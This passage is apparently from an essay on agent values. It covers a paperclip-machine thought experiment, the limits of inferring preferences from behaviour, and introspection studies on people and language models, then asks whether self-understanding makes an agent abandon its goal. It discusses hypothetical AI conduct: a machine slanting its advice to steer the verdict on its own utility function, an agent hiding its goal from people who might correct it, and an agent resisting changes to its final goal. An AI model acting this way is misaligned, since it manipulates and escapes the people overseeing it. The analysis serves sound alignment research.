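Under causal decision theory, the machine can't affect what an imagined society would decide. It therefore gives candid advice, because slanting it would only lose the factory 5 clips, however likely each verdict is. But this depends on the machine knowing that it is the real one. If the copy has the same percepts, the machine can't tell which of the two it is. Suppose it gives each possibility a 50% probability. If it is the real machine, slanting loses 5 clips. If it is the copy, slanting makes the verdict for large clips 40 percentage points more likely, which is worth 20 clips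 to the real factory. On average, slanting gains 7.5 clips, so even a machine that follows causal decision theory would slant its advice.

A possible remedy is for the machine to ignore any influence its choice has on its utility function. It would score each action *a* with the probabilities that the candidate functions had before the choice:

$$\text{evidential: }\sum_U P(U\mid a)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,U]\qquad\qquad \text{remedy: }\sum_U P(U)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid a,U]$$

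If both verdicts start at 50%, candid advice still scores 125, but slanted advice now scores 120. The copy follows the same rule, so it has no reason to slant its advice either. Gaifman's acyclicity principle, which bars an agent from using its own choice as evidence when deciding, would support this remedy. The machine can still learn from other evidence about what the society would decide.

Demski doubts the remedy, with good reason. A copy that ignores its effect on the verdict has no reason to mislead the society or to help it. If candid advice took more work than a careless answer, the machine and its copy would both give the careless answer, even if the society needed good advice to decide sensibly. The designers could imagine a society without a copy of the machine, but that society would have to decide without the machine's help or any experience of living with one.

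The machine also needs starting probabilities for the possible verdicts. The verdict depends on the copy's advice, so to estimate these probabilities, the machine has to predict the choice it is trying to make. It needs this estimate even if it ignores how its choice would change it.

The remedy also can't help if the definition has no consistent answer. Suppose the copy always recommends the clips it expects the society to choose, and the society always chooses the other kind. If the verdict were small clips, a copy that predicted this would recommend them, and the society would choose large ones. If the verdict were large clips, the society would choose small ones. The same contradiction arises in the rule that made a day worth 1 only if its expected utility was below one half. If the society always followed the copy's advice instead, either verdict would be consistent, and the designers'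 definition wouldn't determine which clips the machine should make.

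## How an agent could find out what it values

The clip machine could learn its utility function by opening a file, but an agent's values may be implicit in how it works. Suppose engineers train a network to run a new clip machine, adjusting millions of numbers until the factory runs well. The network turns camera images directly into commands. The machine may still pursue a goal consistently, but that goal isn't written anywhere in its program. The machine could try to infer the goal from its past commands, as an outside observer would, or try to report on the process that produces them.

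A machine that can rewrite itself has a practical reason to find out what it values. Suppose the new machine uses the slow feed from Monday to Thursday and switches every Friday to the fast feed, which jams and makes fewer clips. The machine should correct this Friday habit if it values clips, but protect it if it values a jam at the end of each week.

### A utility function for every policy

Behaviour alone doesn't single out a goal, because every policy is best for a utility function that rewards following it. For a policy π, Everitt and colleagues define this function as

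$$u_{\pi}(h_t)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the latest action is the one that }\pi\text{ prescribes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A robot that spins in circles maximises a function that rewards spinning, and the trained clip machine maximises a function that rewards its weekly schedule, including the jam.

This function doesn't help a machine find its goal. Writing it down requires the entire policy, so the machine can't use the function to predict anything it couldn't already predict from the policy.

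Limiting what a utility function may depend on could exclude some such functions. Imagine a machine that is offered clips or staples, then staples or rivets, then rivets or clips, and always takes the first option. If its utility depends only on what it ends up with, it can't strictly prefer every item it takes, because it would have to rank clips above staples, staples above rivets and rivets above clips. A function that scores all three equally would fit, but would give the machine no reason to take the first item. Behaviour can therefore count against some goals once the inputs are limited. But whoever interprets the behaviour has to choose the limit, and it still doesn't rule out a machine that prefers clips but habitually takes the first thing on offer.

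### Separating values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem for an observer who wants to learn what a person values. They describe the person by a pair (*p*, *R*). The reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, and the planner *p* is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair is compatible with the person's policy π if

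$$p(R)=\pi.$$

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, π, and how the environment works. It can predict what the person would do in any situation, so it would learn nothing from further observation. Yet every reward function is still possible, because for any *R* there is a planner that ignores *R* and outputs π, and the pair of that planner and *R* is compatible with the policy.

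Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward function, but the gaps they knew about are less serious than the one an imperfect planner creates. Doubling every reward, or adding the same constant to all of them, doesn't matter because it changes no decision. If an observer has seen a perfect planner in only a few environments, watching it in more can help narrow down its reward function. With an imperfect planner, more environments don't necessarily help, because each new action could reflect either a value or a mistake.

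A helper that acts on the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. Define the regret of a policy as the amount by which its expected reward falls short of the best possible. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, which shows that for any policy π the helper might follow,

$$\max_{R}\,\text{Regret}(\pi,R)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\max_{\pi',R}\,\text{Regret}(\pi',R).$$

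Under some reward function, the helper's policy is at least half as bad as the worst that any policy could do under any reward function. Behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function, so the helper can't rule out that one.

Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. The trained clip machine's schedule shows which pairs are competing:

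| What the machine wants | How it plans | What would serve its goal better |
|---|---|---|
| As many clips as possible | Well, except on Fridays | Using the slow feed on Fridays |
| As few clips as possible | Badly, except on Fridays | Using the fast feed every day |
| Nothing | It follows the schedule whatever its goal | Nothing |
| To follow exactly this schedule | It takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Nothing |
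| To depart from this schedule | It takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Using the other feed every day |

All five explanations predict exactly the same commands. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like the last three degenerate, and they show that such pairs are always among the simplest:

1. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the policy, since one only has to apply the planner to the reward function. That takes one short instruction.
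2. Given the policy, a few more lines produce any of the degenerate pairs. For example, the fourth row needs a reward function that pays 1 for following the policy, and a planner that picks whatever pays most.
3. So a degenerate pair is never much more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

The second row illustrates a separate result, that reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and barely lengthens the program. So even if the first row is correct, its exact opposite is about as simple.

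Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which these small steps take little code. Somebody could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair, but they would need to know the correct pair first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't remove it either, because other degenerate pairs can divide the complexity in any proportion.

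Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that the explanation people would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An accurate account of such a person would have to say how strong this bias is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Describing the behaviour alone doesn't settle these details, because people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument. Simplicity would still be insufficient even if the accepted explanation were as simple as any other, because its opposite would be equally simple.

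Something other than simplicity has to break the tie. It has to be an assumption about what an agent is likely to value or what counts as roughly rational, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. Observation can't supply it. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Researchers commonly assume that an agent chooses each option with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's value, so that its mistakes are random and large ones are rare. This rules out the second row of the table, but it handles the first badly. A machine that jams the press every Friday for a year isn't making random mistakes, so an observer using this assumption would conclude that it likes something about Friday jams.

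### Whether it helps to be the agent in question

Suppose the clip machine reads through its own log. It is then in the position of Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, or a slightly worse one, because an agent can't always work out what it would do in situations it hasn't met. It might spread its probabilities over several utility functions, as in the mixtures described earlier. But if two pairs both predict its behaviour with certainty, then by Bayes' rule

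$$\frac{P(p_1,R_1\mid \text{log})}{P(p_2,R_2\mid \text{log})}=\frac{P(p_1,R_1)}{P(p_2,R_2)}.$$

If an agent initially thinks it is equally likely to want more paperclips or fewer, reading a thousand years of its own log would not change those probabilities.

The machine could look at its program instead. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player called Alice. She has a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but her opponent Bob is betting as though he has that pair. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. She may want money and be calling because the odds favour her. She may also be in love with Bob, want him to win, and think from his confidence that he will. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

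If Alice were a program, reading her code might show what she values. One version of Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But reading the code works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance. A trained network has no such labels, so someone would first have to work out which parts represent beliefs and which represent goals.

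An engineer with a copy of the network could do this as well as the machine could. The machine has an advantage only if the part of it that produces reports can use the part that makes choices in a way that someone reading its log can't. Experiments can test for such an advantage by comparing an agent's reports with an outsider's guesses.

### People reporting their own preferences

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and mostly make up explanations afterwards. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested this claim for choices that involve weighing several attributes. Each participant made 100 choices between two rental homes or two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as the size of a home and the traffic nearby,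 or the quality of a film's plot. Afterwards, participants reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

Morris and colleagues estimated the actual weights by finding those that best fitted each person's choices. They allowed for shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute or counting which option was better on more attributes. Only about 40% of participants seemed to be adding up graded weights in the textbook way. For each person, Morris and colleagues then calculated the correlation between the reported and the fitted weights, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship:

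| Choices | Average correlation | Average without people who used a single attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Homes, the same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Films | 0.57 | 0.52 |

This was better than specialists expected. Morris and colleagues described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction was 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which three gave. People were worse at reporting which combination of shortcuts they had used. Between 35% and 47% got it completely right, compared with about 17% by chance.

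Morris and colleagues also recruited observers, showed each of them all the choices one participant had made, and asked them to state that participant's weights. Only the observers earned more for accurate answers, but their average correlation was still 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films. The participants therefore knew something about their weights that the observers didn't learn from the choices alone.

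People might get that extra knowledge without observing their own minds, by remembering earlier choices between homes, for example, or by having a theory that they are the sort of person who hates small rooms. Morris and colleagues found some evidence against these explanations. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the person they judged. Morris and colleagues consider introspection more plausible but do not claim to have established it. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the measured traits, including how introspective people thought they were, reliably predicted it.

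### Language models reporting their own preferences

With people, researchers have to estimate preferences that were there before the experiment. With a language model, they can create new ones. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between flats. Each character had five random weights between −100 and +100, one for each attribute of the options, and chose the option with the higher weighted sum:

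$$\text{score}=w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_5x_5,$$

where each $x_i$ is the option's value for one attribute on a standard scale.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are +80 for floor area and −50 for ceiling height, and that two flats are equal in every other way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first flat has an area of 0.9 and a ceiling height of 0.8, which together contribute 72 − 40 = 32. The second has an area of 0.5 and a ceiling height of 0.1, which contribute 40 − 5 = 35. Macbeth chooses the second flat, although it is smaller, because its ceilings are much lower.

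Plunkett and colleagues trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 50 such choices for each character. The training examples contained the options and choices but never the weights. The models learned the preferences well. The weights that best explained their new choices correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the weights the researchers had picked.

They then asked the models to imagine making a choice for each character and to report only how heavily they were weighting each attribute. Each question came in a new conversation, so a model couldn't look back at its choices and infer the weights from them. The table gives the correlation between the weights each model reported and the weights that best explained its choices:

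| Preferences and training | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Guessing from common sense explains very little of the first row's figures. Training on choices wasn't perfect, so a model might have kept some common-sense preferences, such as a preference for large flats, and common sense would then have helped it guess its own weights. To check this, Plunkett and colleagues asked the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices, the same questions. The original models' answers had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights the trained models were using.

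Plunkett and colleagues trained the models in self-report by showing them the correct weights for half the characters and testing them on the other half, then swapping the halves. The models became better at reporting weights they had not been shown. They also became better at reporting their native preferences, meaning those they already had for characters that appeared in none of the training, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal.

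The figures for native preferences are weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because common sense could shape both the choice and the report. The assumption that most people like cheap cereal could lead a model to choose it for Jean Valjean and also to report a preference for it, even if the choice and the report were otherwise unrelated. Training in self-report may have partly taught the models to express such assumptions as numbers.

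Plunkett and colleagues point out that the trained models did about as well as people. The highest correlation the researchers know of for people is about 0.80. The comparison is loose because the people reported their own preferences over nine attributes, while the models reported fictional characters' preferences over five.

### Retrieving a fact or observing a process

A model could give an accurate report about itself without observing how it chooses. Suppose the training that gave the clip machine its Friday habit also put a note in its memory reading "I use the fast feed on Fridays". When somebody asks about its habits, the machine retrieves the note. The answer is correct, but the machine would keep giving it even if an engineer later changed the part of the network that picks the feed.

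Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the attribute-weight experiments the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature, and they accept that the models couldn't have worked out the weights from the questions. But they object that training on a character's choices may also have updated what the model knows about that character's preferences. The model's report could then be a stored fact about itself, retrieved like any other fact. Plunkett and colleagues raised a similar possibility themselves and take no position on whether the models introspect.

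Singh and colleagues add that the models' advantage over outsiders depends on what the outsiders are allowed to do. An outsider can't guess the weights from the question alone, but can estimate them by asking the model to make many choices, as Plunkett and colleagues did.

Singh and colleagues say that introspection in the strong sense requires an internal state that represents another of the system's states. Accurate reports don't show that a system has such a state, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal quantity went above a threshold. The rule might be right every time and still work like any other detector. Better evidence would be a state that the system also uses for other purposes, such as deciding how confident to be, and that doesn't respond to misleading cues.

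Singh and colleagues' own experiments show how a misleading cue can produce an apparent success. Earlier research had found that some models could detect when an experimenter had altered their internal activity to represent a particular concept. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they didn't alter the model's internal activity but filled the prompt with statements that it was obsessed with the concept. Two models that had seemed able to detect internal alterations often reported them in these trials too. Even when the researchers offered "prompt manipulation" as a third possible answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish it from internal alteration. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual. This doesn't show that the reports of attribute weights have the same weakness, since those experiments asked for specific numbers.

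Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for the causes of accurate reports inside the network. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models, whose internal workings researchers can examine. Choosing well and reporting accurately turned out to be separate achievements. Models of every size learned to choose for the characters, but of the five sizes in the main comparison, only the largest showed signs of learning to report the weights. In a tuned version of that model, the reports improved long after the choices had:

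| Stage of training | Match between choices and intended weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Step 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

This training used only choices, not self-reports. Between the two stages, the information about preferences also moved five or six layers earlier in the network, which processes its input through 64 layers in sequence. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the model could report its preferences only once this information appeared early enough for its existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use it. A second experiment supports this. A smaller model with 40 layers reported its preferences badly when they trained all of its layers, but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

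Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether accurate reports share a cause with the choices they describe. They made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair learned the same new character from the same data and chose well, but one started from the stage with accurate reports and the other from the stage with inaccurate ones. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. They scored the similarity of the two patterns, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The average was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

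These scores are estimates, so the researchers also intervened on the models directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the model's behaviour on the other task this restored. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the inaccurate ones to restore the same amount.

This counts against one version of the retrieval objection, in which the report comes from a note unconnected with the choice. In the accurate models, the choice and the report seem to depend partly on the same stored information. The model may still be retrieving a fact in both cases, for example by looking up that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings both when it chooses a flat and when it reports his preferences. This might be good enough for an agent that wants to know its values, since a change to the stored preference would change both what it does and what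 it reports. But the agent would not be observing how it chooses, and the retrieval wouldn't meet Singh and colleagues' stricter definition.

The method also can't yet show whether a particular model's report has the right cause. Scores varied widely among the accurate models and overlapped with those of the inaccurate ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate model with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gets the right answer through an unrelated process. Every accurate model also started from the later stage of training and every inaccurate one from the earlier stage, so some of the difference in scores between the two groups may come from the starting point.

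### From attribute weights to values

The experiments show that a system can report, with moderate accuracy, quantities that guide its choices even though nobody has written them down for it. So an agent doesn't need a readable utility function to know something about what it values. But these tasks are much easier than the trained clip machine's problem.

For one thing, the questions list the attributes, so the model only has to put a number on floor area and ceiling height, not discover that those are the things it cares about. Asked to weigh speed, noise and the quality of the wire, the clip machine could answer accurately without mentioning clips.

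A weight also doesn't show whether an agent wants something for its own sake or as a means to something else. The clip machine might report a weight of 80 for good wire only because good wire makes more clips. To find out, someone would have to offer it good wire that made no difference to its output. The models in these experiments never had to make this distinction, because the characters' weights were random and served no further purpose.

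The models also had nothing to gain by misreporting, whereas a realistic agent has a reason to hide its goal from people who might correct it. Even if such an agent learned to report its weights accurately in harmless cases, it might not do so when the report could lead people to rewrite its goal. Training in self-report also needs some examples with known answers, which are hard to get for goals that nobody chose deliberately.

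The measurement relies on a normative assumption. Plunkett and colleagues, and Morris and colleagues, find the weights that best explain an agent's choices by assuming that it tries to pick the option it prefers. This assumption is very reasonable, but the data don't establish it. Two of the mid-sized models that Atkinson and colleagues trained chose well, but the weights they reported correlated negatively with the weights that explained their choices. The natural conclusion is that they misreported their preferences. But each model could also have had roughly the preferences it reported and always picked the option it liked less. That would explain the choices equally well and the reports better. The reason to reject this explanation, implausible as it is, is a view about how agents normally work.

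Asking the agent doesn't avoid the problem, because its answers are part of its behaviour too, and treating them as sincere is another assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that people's own assessments could settle what they value, since even the order of the questions can change the answers. Evidence from inside a network can show that a report and a choice have a common cause, but not whether that cause is a value or a mistake. The clip machine might report, accurately and for the right reasons, that it puts a weight of 60 on using the fast feed on Fridays. To decide whether to fix the habit, it would still need a standard for what counts as a mistake, and its weights don't include one.

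## Whether self-understanding gives an agent reason to reject its goal

The clip machine might also find out how it came to value what it does. Suppose it reads an old email showing that its designers chose clips because the building they bought already had a clip press in it. If the seller had left a staple press instead, the machine would have wanted staples. Many people expect an intelligent machine to think again about clips after learning something like this. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

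1. A self-aware agent can find out that somebody else gave it its goal, or that it has the goal by accident.
2. Finding this out gives the agent a reason to question the goal.
3. An agent that questions a goal as pointless as making clips will find nothing to support it, and will drop it.
4. So a sufficiently self-aware clip maximiser would stop making clips.

Few would deny that a machine could discover where its goal came from, but the argument also needs this discovery to give the machine a reason to question the goal. "Reason" could mean something that ought to affect the machine's choices. The machine could have a reason of this kind and ignore it, so having one doesn't tell us what the machine will do. If "reason" instead means something that will affect its choices, anyone making the argument has to explain how the discovery would lower the score that a paperclip maximiser, for example,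 gives to making paperclips.

Learning where a belief came from often gives an agent a reason to question it. If the machine believes it has 40 coils of wire, then finds that a programmer typed in 40 as a placeholder, it should count the coils, because the belief is supposed to match the number it actually has. The argument works only if the clip function is also supposed to match something. Its defenders have suggested the score the machine could get, what its designers intended, and a general idea of what makes a goal valid.

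### Choosing the function with the highest score

In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Pei Wang debated whether an advanced AI's goals would stay fixed as it learned. Muehlhauser was then director of the Singularity Institute, which studied AI safety, and Wang was an AI researcher at Temple University. A reader suggested in the comments that an agent able to examine its own implementation in full detail would compare utility functions and adopt the one that gave it the most utility.

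Suppose the factory could make either 100 clips a day or 300 staples:

| Plan | Score by the clip function | Score by the staple function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the clip function and make clips | 100 | 0 |
| Adopt the staple function and make staples | 0 | 300 |

The clip machine compares the two figures in the clip column and keeps its function. The reader's agent would instead score each plan by the function it would have under that plan, so it would compare 100 with 300 and switch to staples. The reader accepted that the clip function gives the switch a low score, but thought this would stop only an agent with an extra goal of never changing its goals. The reader thought that people probably have such a goal but that a machine might not.

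Others replied that the machine doesn't need an extra goal, since its clip function already gives it a reason not to switch. The machine could reject its goal only by judging it against a higher standard, and a final goal is by definition the highest standard an agent has.

Comparing 100 with 300 requires a standard too, and neither function provides one. If the clip function gave four points per clip, the clip machine would behave as before, but the reader's agent would now compare 400 with 300 and keep making clips. An agent that chose this way would end up with a function that gave everything the highest possible number, much like the hedonistic agent described earlier. Such an agent wants high scores from the start. Better self-knowledge would help it get them, but wouldn't make the clip machine want scores instead of clips.

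The reader also imagined a researcher watching two agents in separate simulations, one that cares about paperclips and one that cares about things like exploration and jellyfish, and asking which is happier. The other side replied that the agents might have nothing like happiness, and that even if they did, the paperclip agent would care about happiness only if its utility function included it.

### Reading the program as evidence of a purpose

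An essay in another forum thread proposes that the machine should judge its goal by the purpose its designers had in mind. In the essay, people less capable than the machine wrote its program, so it can probably make more clips by looking for their mistakes. While looking, it finds the lines that define its goal.

The essay compares these lines to a sign saying that the machine's programmers made an error and that its real goal is to shut down. The machine would have to ask whether the sign was right, so it should ask the same about the file. The file only describes how the machine is, and the machine cannot derive from that description how it ought to be, however intelligent it is. The essay suggests that the machine might then decide its true goal is whatever its designers meant, which would give it a reason to stay in contact with them.

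Several readers answered that the machine evaluates the sign by running its program, which includes the file. The machine will treat the file as evidence about its proper goal only if the program makes it do so. Otherwise, like the machine that counted bent clips, it could know what its designers meant and still act as before.

One reader told a story about aliens who prove that they designed human DNA. The aliens explain that they meant people to torture their families, and that people love them instead because of a typing error. They offer a device that will correct everyone's brain. Someone who checked the DNA and confirmed the aliens' claim would presumably still refuse to use the device.

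The essay's writer objected that humans, unlike the imagined machine, don't have a single goal written down in one place. But this difference seems to count against the essay, because people can question their values in many ways and the aliens' intentions still wouldn't move them. By the end of the discussion, the writer had accepted the orthogonality thesis.

### Whether a goal has to be valid

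Totschnig (2020) makes a philosophical version of the argument in *Fully Autonomous AI*. In robotics, an autonomous system works without human guidance, but philosophers often use the word for an agent that chooses its own goal. Totschnig argues that an AI could be autonomous in the philosophers' sense. He calls the usual case for goal preservation the finality argument and objects that it treats an agent's goal as separate from its understanding of the world.

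Part of Totschnig's objection concerns what the goal means. An object shaped like a paperclip might not count as one if there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. A machine that concluded this would have no reason to turn the whole planet into such objects. The philosopher Steve Petersen, who raised this example, suggested that designers might avoid the problem by defining a paperclip technically, by its alloy, shape and range of sizes. Totschnig replies that technical terms depend on scientific theories, which can turn out to be wrong. If somebody gave us a goal stated in terms of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning objects released, we would have to choose between what that person meant and what they would have meant if they had known modern chemistry.

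De Blanc's work on ontological crises shows how hard this difficulty is to resolve. But the difficulty leads the machine to reinterpret its goal rather than reject it. Totschnig accepts that the goal might stay the same in name, but argues that in practice the machine would still be deciding its own goal. The email about the press plays no part in this process, which would happen even if the designers had chosen clips for excellent reasons.

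The other part is about validity and is closer to the popular argument. Totschnig reasons that an AI with a general understanding of the world would also understand what goals are. It would know that a goal gets its force from a value it serves, and that a goal without such a basis is irrelevant. It would therefore adopt only goals that seemed valid given the values it recognised. He considers this argument incontrovertible.

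However, the machine could understand validity without caring about it. It could write an accurate essay on why people think goals need a basis, just as it could explain the rules of a religion it didn't follow. If it judges clip-making by other values, then clips were never its final goal. If it has no other values, it doesn't gain any by understanding how goals usually get their force.

Totschnig answers that the machine would find values somewhere. Philosophers disagree about whether values come from the objective world, reason, an agent's evolution or its own will, and he argues that we should expect the machine to change its goal on any of these views. This is hardest to accept if values come from an agent's own will, since the clip function may be the only thing the clip machine has that resembles a will. If values come from the objective world or from reason, Totschnig also has to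 show that they would motivate any agent that recognised them.

Totschnig thinks his opponents model future AI on today's machines, which carry out fixed tasks in narrow domains, when they should expect it to have a general understanding like ours. In a research ethics blog post about the paper, Segerdahl (2022) suspects that projecting the right human self-image on future AI has become a goal of the whole discussion, and asks whether that goal is meaningful.

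### Agents without a separate utility function

The reply that every comparison needs a standard works best for a machine that stores its utility function in a file, but Wang had a different kind of agent in mind. In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources, so AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, doesn't count as intelligent. An adaptive system uses its beliefs to derive new goals from its original ones. The new goals don't have to follow logically from the old ones, may conflict with one another, and may come to dominate the system's decisions. Wang therefore expects an AI's experience to shape its goals as much as its design does, and thinks that making it safe will mostly mean educating it.

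Muehlhauser replied that such a system would change its instrumental goals but would have a reason to preserve its final ones. This assumes that the final goals keep control of the system's decisions. Suppose a clip machine of Wang's kind starts stocking wire because it needs wire to make clips. After years of practice, it protects its stock so strongly that it won't release any wire to the press. An ordinary clip machine would see this as a fault, because it judges everything by the number of clips. Wang's machine might no longer have any motive strong enough to correct the habit. But this drift could happen even if the machine learned nothing about itself.

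The researcher Jessica Taylor has argued more generally that advanced agents don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay fixed. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values without leading all agents to the same ones. One argument for it is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same choices. Let *P* be a machine's probabilities for the possible states *w* of the world, and *U* its utility for doing action *a* in each state. Pick any positive weight *k* for each state, and define

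$$P'(w)=\frac{k(w)\,P(w)}{Z},\qquad U'(a,w)=\frac{U(a,w)}{k(w)},$$

where *Z* makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When the second machine calculates an expected utility, the weights cancel:

$$\sum_w P'(w)\,U'(a,w)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w).$$

All the second machine's scores are the first machine's scores divided by *Z*, so the two machines always choose the same action. Suppose a refitted press makes 150 clips a day if its new parts are sound and 50 if they are faulty, while the old press makes 100 either way. Ignoring the day lost to the refit, and giving a weight of 2 to the state in which the parts are sound, the two machines compare as follows:

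| | First machine | Second machine |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the parts are sound | 80% | 89% |
| Value of a clip if the parts are sound | 1 | 0.5 |
| Value of a clip if the parts are faulty | 1 | 1 |
| Score for refitting | 130 | 72.2 |
| Score for keeping the old press | 100 | 55.6 |

Both machines refit. Taylor reasons that if some of what we call values could equally well be beliefs, and beliefs change as an agent becomes more intelligent, then values probably change too. Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments. The obvious gap is that even if an observer can't tell the two machines apart by their choices, each could still store its beliefs and its utility function in separate files.

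Taylor's argument from logical uncertainty is harder to answer. An agent with limited computing power has to estimate the answers to mathematical questions before it can work them out. In a method called logical induction, many small programs bet on mathematical statements, and the prices of the bets serve as the agent's probabilities. With more time, some probabilities settle because the agent finds a proof. For statements that cannot be proved or disproved, the probabilities depend partly on the agent's starting point, but the agent still adjusts them to fit its other beliefs. If such an agent also represented its values as statements of this kind, further thought would change them too, and it would have no clearly separate set of values that stayed fixed.

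Human values may work similarly. Taylor notes that people form and revise many of their values through language and argument, and that brains don't seem to have a value component that reflection can't reach. Learning where a value came from could matter to such an agent, because the discovery might conflict with something else it cares about. Someone who values fairness might stop looking down on foreigners after realising that the attitude came entirely from childhood teasing. Fairness gives that person a standard for judging the attitude, even though no single utility function contains all their standards.

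Such an agent may also be unable to protect its values the way a realistic agent protects its utility function. A forum writer argues that nobody can know exactly how learning something will change them, since predicting this fully would require having learned it already. An agent determined to keep its goal would therefore have to refuse to learn anything, just as Gandhi would have had to avoid new books in case one changed his mind about violence. A commenter replies that one can be sure what a computation will do without knowing its result. For example, a programmer can be confident that a program will calculate the trillionth digit of pi without knowing the digit.

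The commenter's reply works for a machine that can check that learning will change its model of the factory but not its utility function. It works less well for the trained clip machine, which has no file to check. If the same numbers in its network hold both its knowledge of wire and its interest in clips, the machine may have no way to be sure that updating one won't change the other.

### Goals that call for their own revision

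An agent's goal can also require it to treat its own code as evidence. The essay on self-inspection describes a program that reads other software, works out what the programmers and users wanted from it, and improves it once the designers approve. If run on its own code, the program would look for differences between what it does and what people meant it to do. If it read the email about the press, it might well ask its designers whether they still wanted clips.

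Such a program can find its present instructions mistaken, because it has a standard to check them against. But the standard is a final goal, so the program has the usual reason to protect it. It would switch from making clips to making staples if its designers wanted staples, but it would resist being changed into a program that ignored what they wanted. The clip machine that followed an order sheet likewise accepted new orders but not changes to the rule for reading them.

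The popular argument seems to require a more radical standard, such as a rule that the machine discard any goal somebody else gave it. The designers would have given it that rule too, so the rule would apply to itself as well as to the goal of making clips. If the machine discarded the rule first, it would have no reason left to give up making clips. If it discarded the clip goal first and then the rule, it might have no goal at all. A rule against goals that arose by accident has the same problem if the rule itself arose by accident.

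This is a general problem for the second premise, because any standard the machine could use to question clips also came from its designers, its training or some other cause it didn't choose. If such an origin were enough to discredit a goal, it would discredit the standard too. A more moderate rule could avoid this by objecting only to certain origins, such as mistakes or deception, but the agent would already have to care whether its goals came from them.

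### Whether such agents are possible

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that advocates of AI safety often switch between the easily defended claim that a highly intelligent agent could in theory have almost any goal and the harder-to-defend claim that unfriendly AI is likely. People who argue from self-awareness sometimes make the opposite switch, concluding that a reflective clip maximiser could not exist because they doubt anyone would build one. Whether it would be fully rational for such an agent to go on making clips is a third question.

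Such an agent is impossible only if every sufficiently self-aware agent would give up a goal like making clips. Bostrom notes that this is unlikely on David Hume's account of motivation, which holds that beliefs can't motivate an action without a desire. On that account, the email changes only the machine's beliefs, so the machine would stop making clips only if the email was relevant to another of its desires.

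Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs motivate people on their own. A very intelligent agent might still have a desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might never form them. It might also work so differently from us that it had nothing much like human beliefs and desires. The theorem that a realistic agent keeps its goal also supports the thesis, because it holds even if the agent knows everything about itself, including where its goal came from.

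### Whether real agents would resemble them

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a highly intelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, and that an intelligent system can understand human morality without adopting it. It disputes the expectation that a self-reflective system that keeps improving will keep a simple goal it learned in training. The essay builds on Taylor's thesis and on the philosopher Nick Land's view that intelligence tends to become its own goal.

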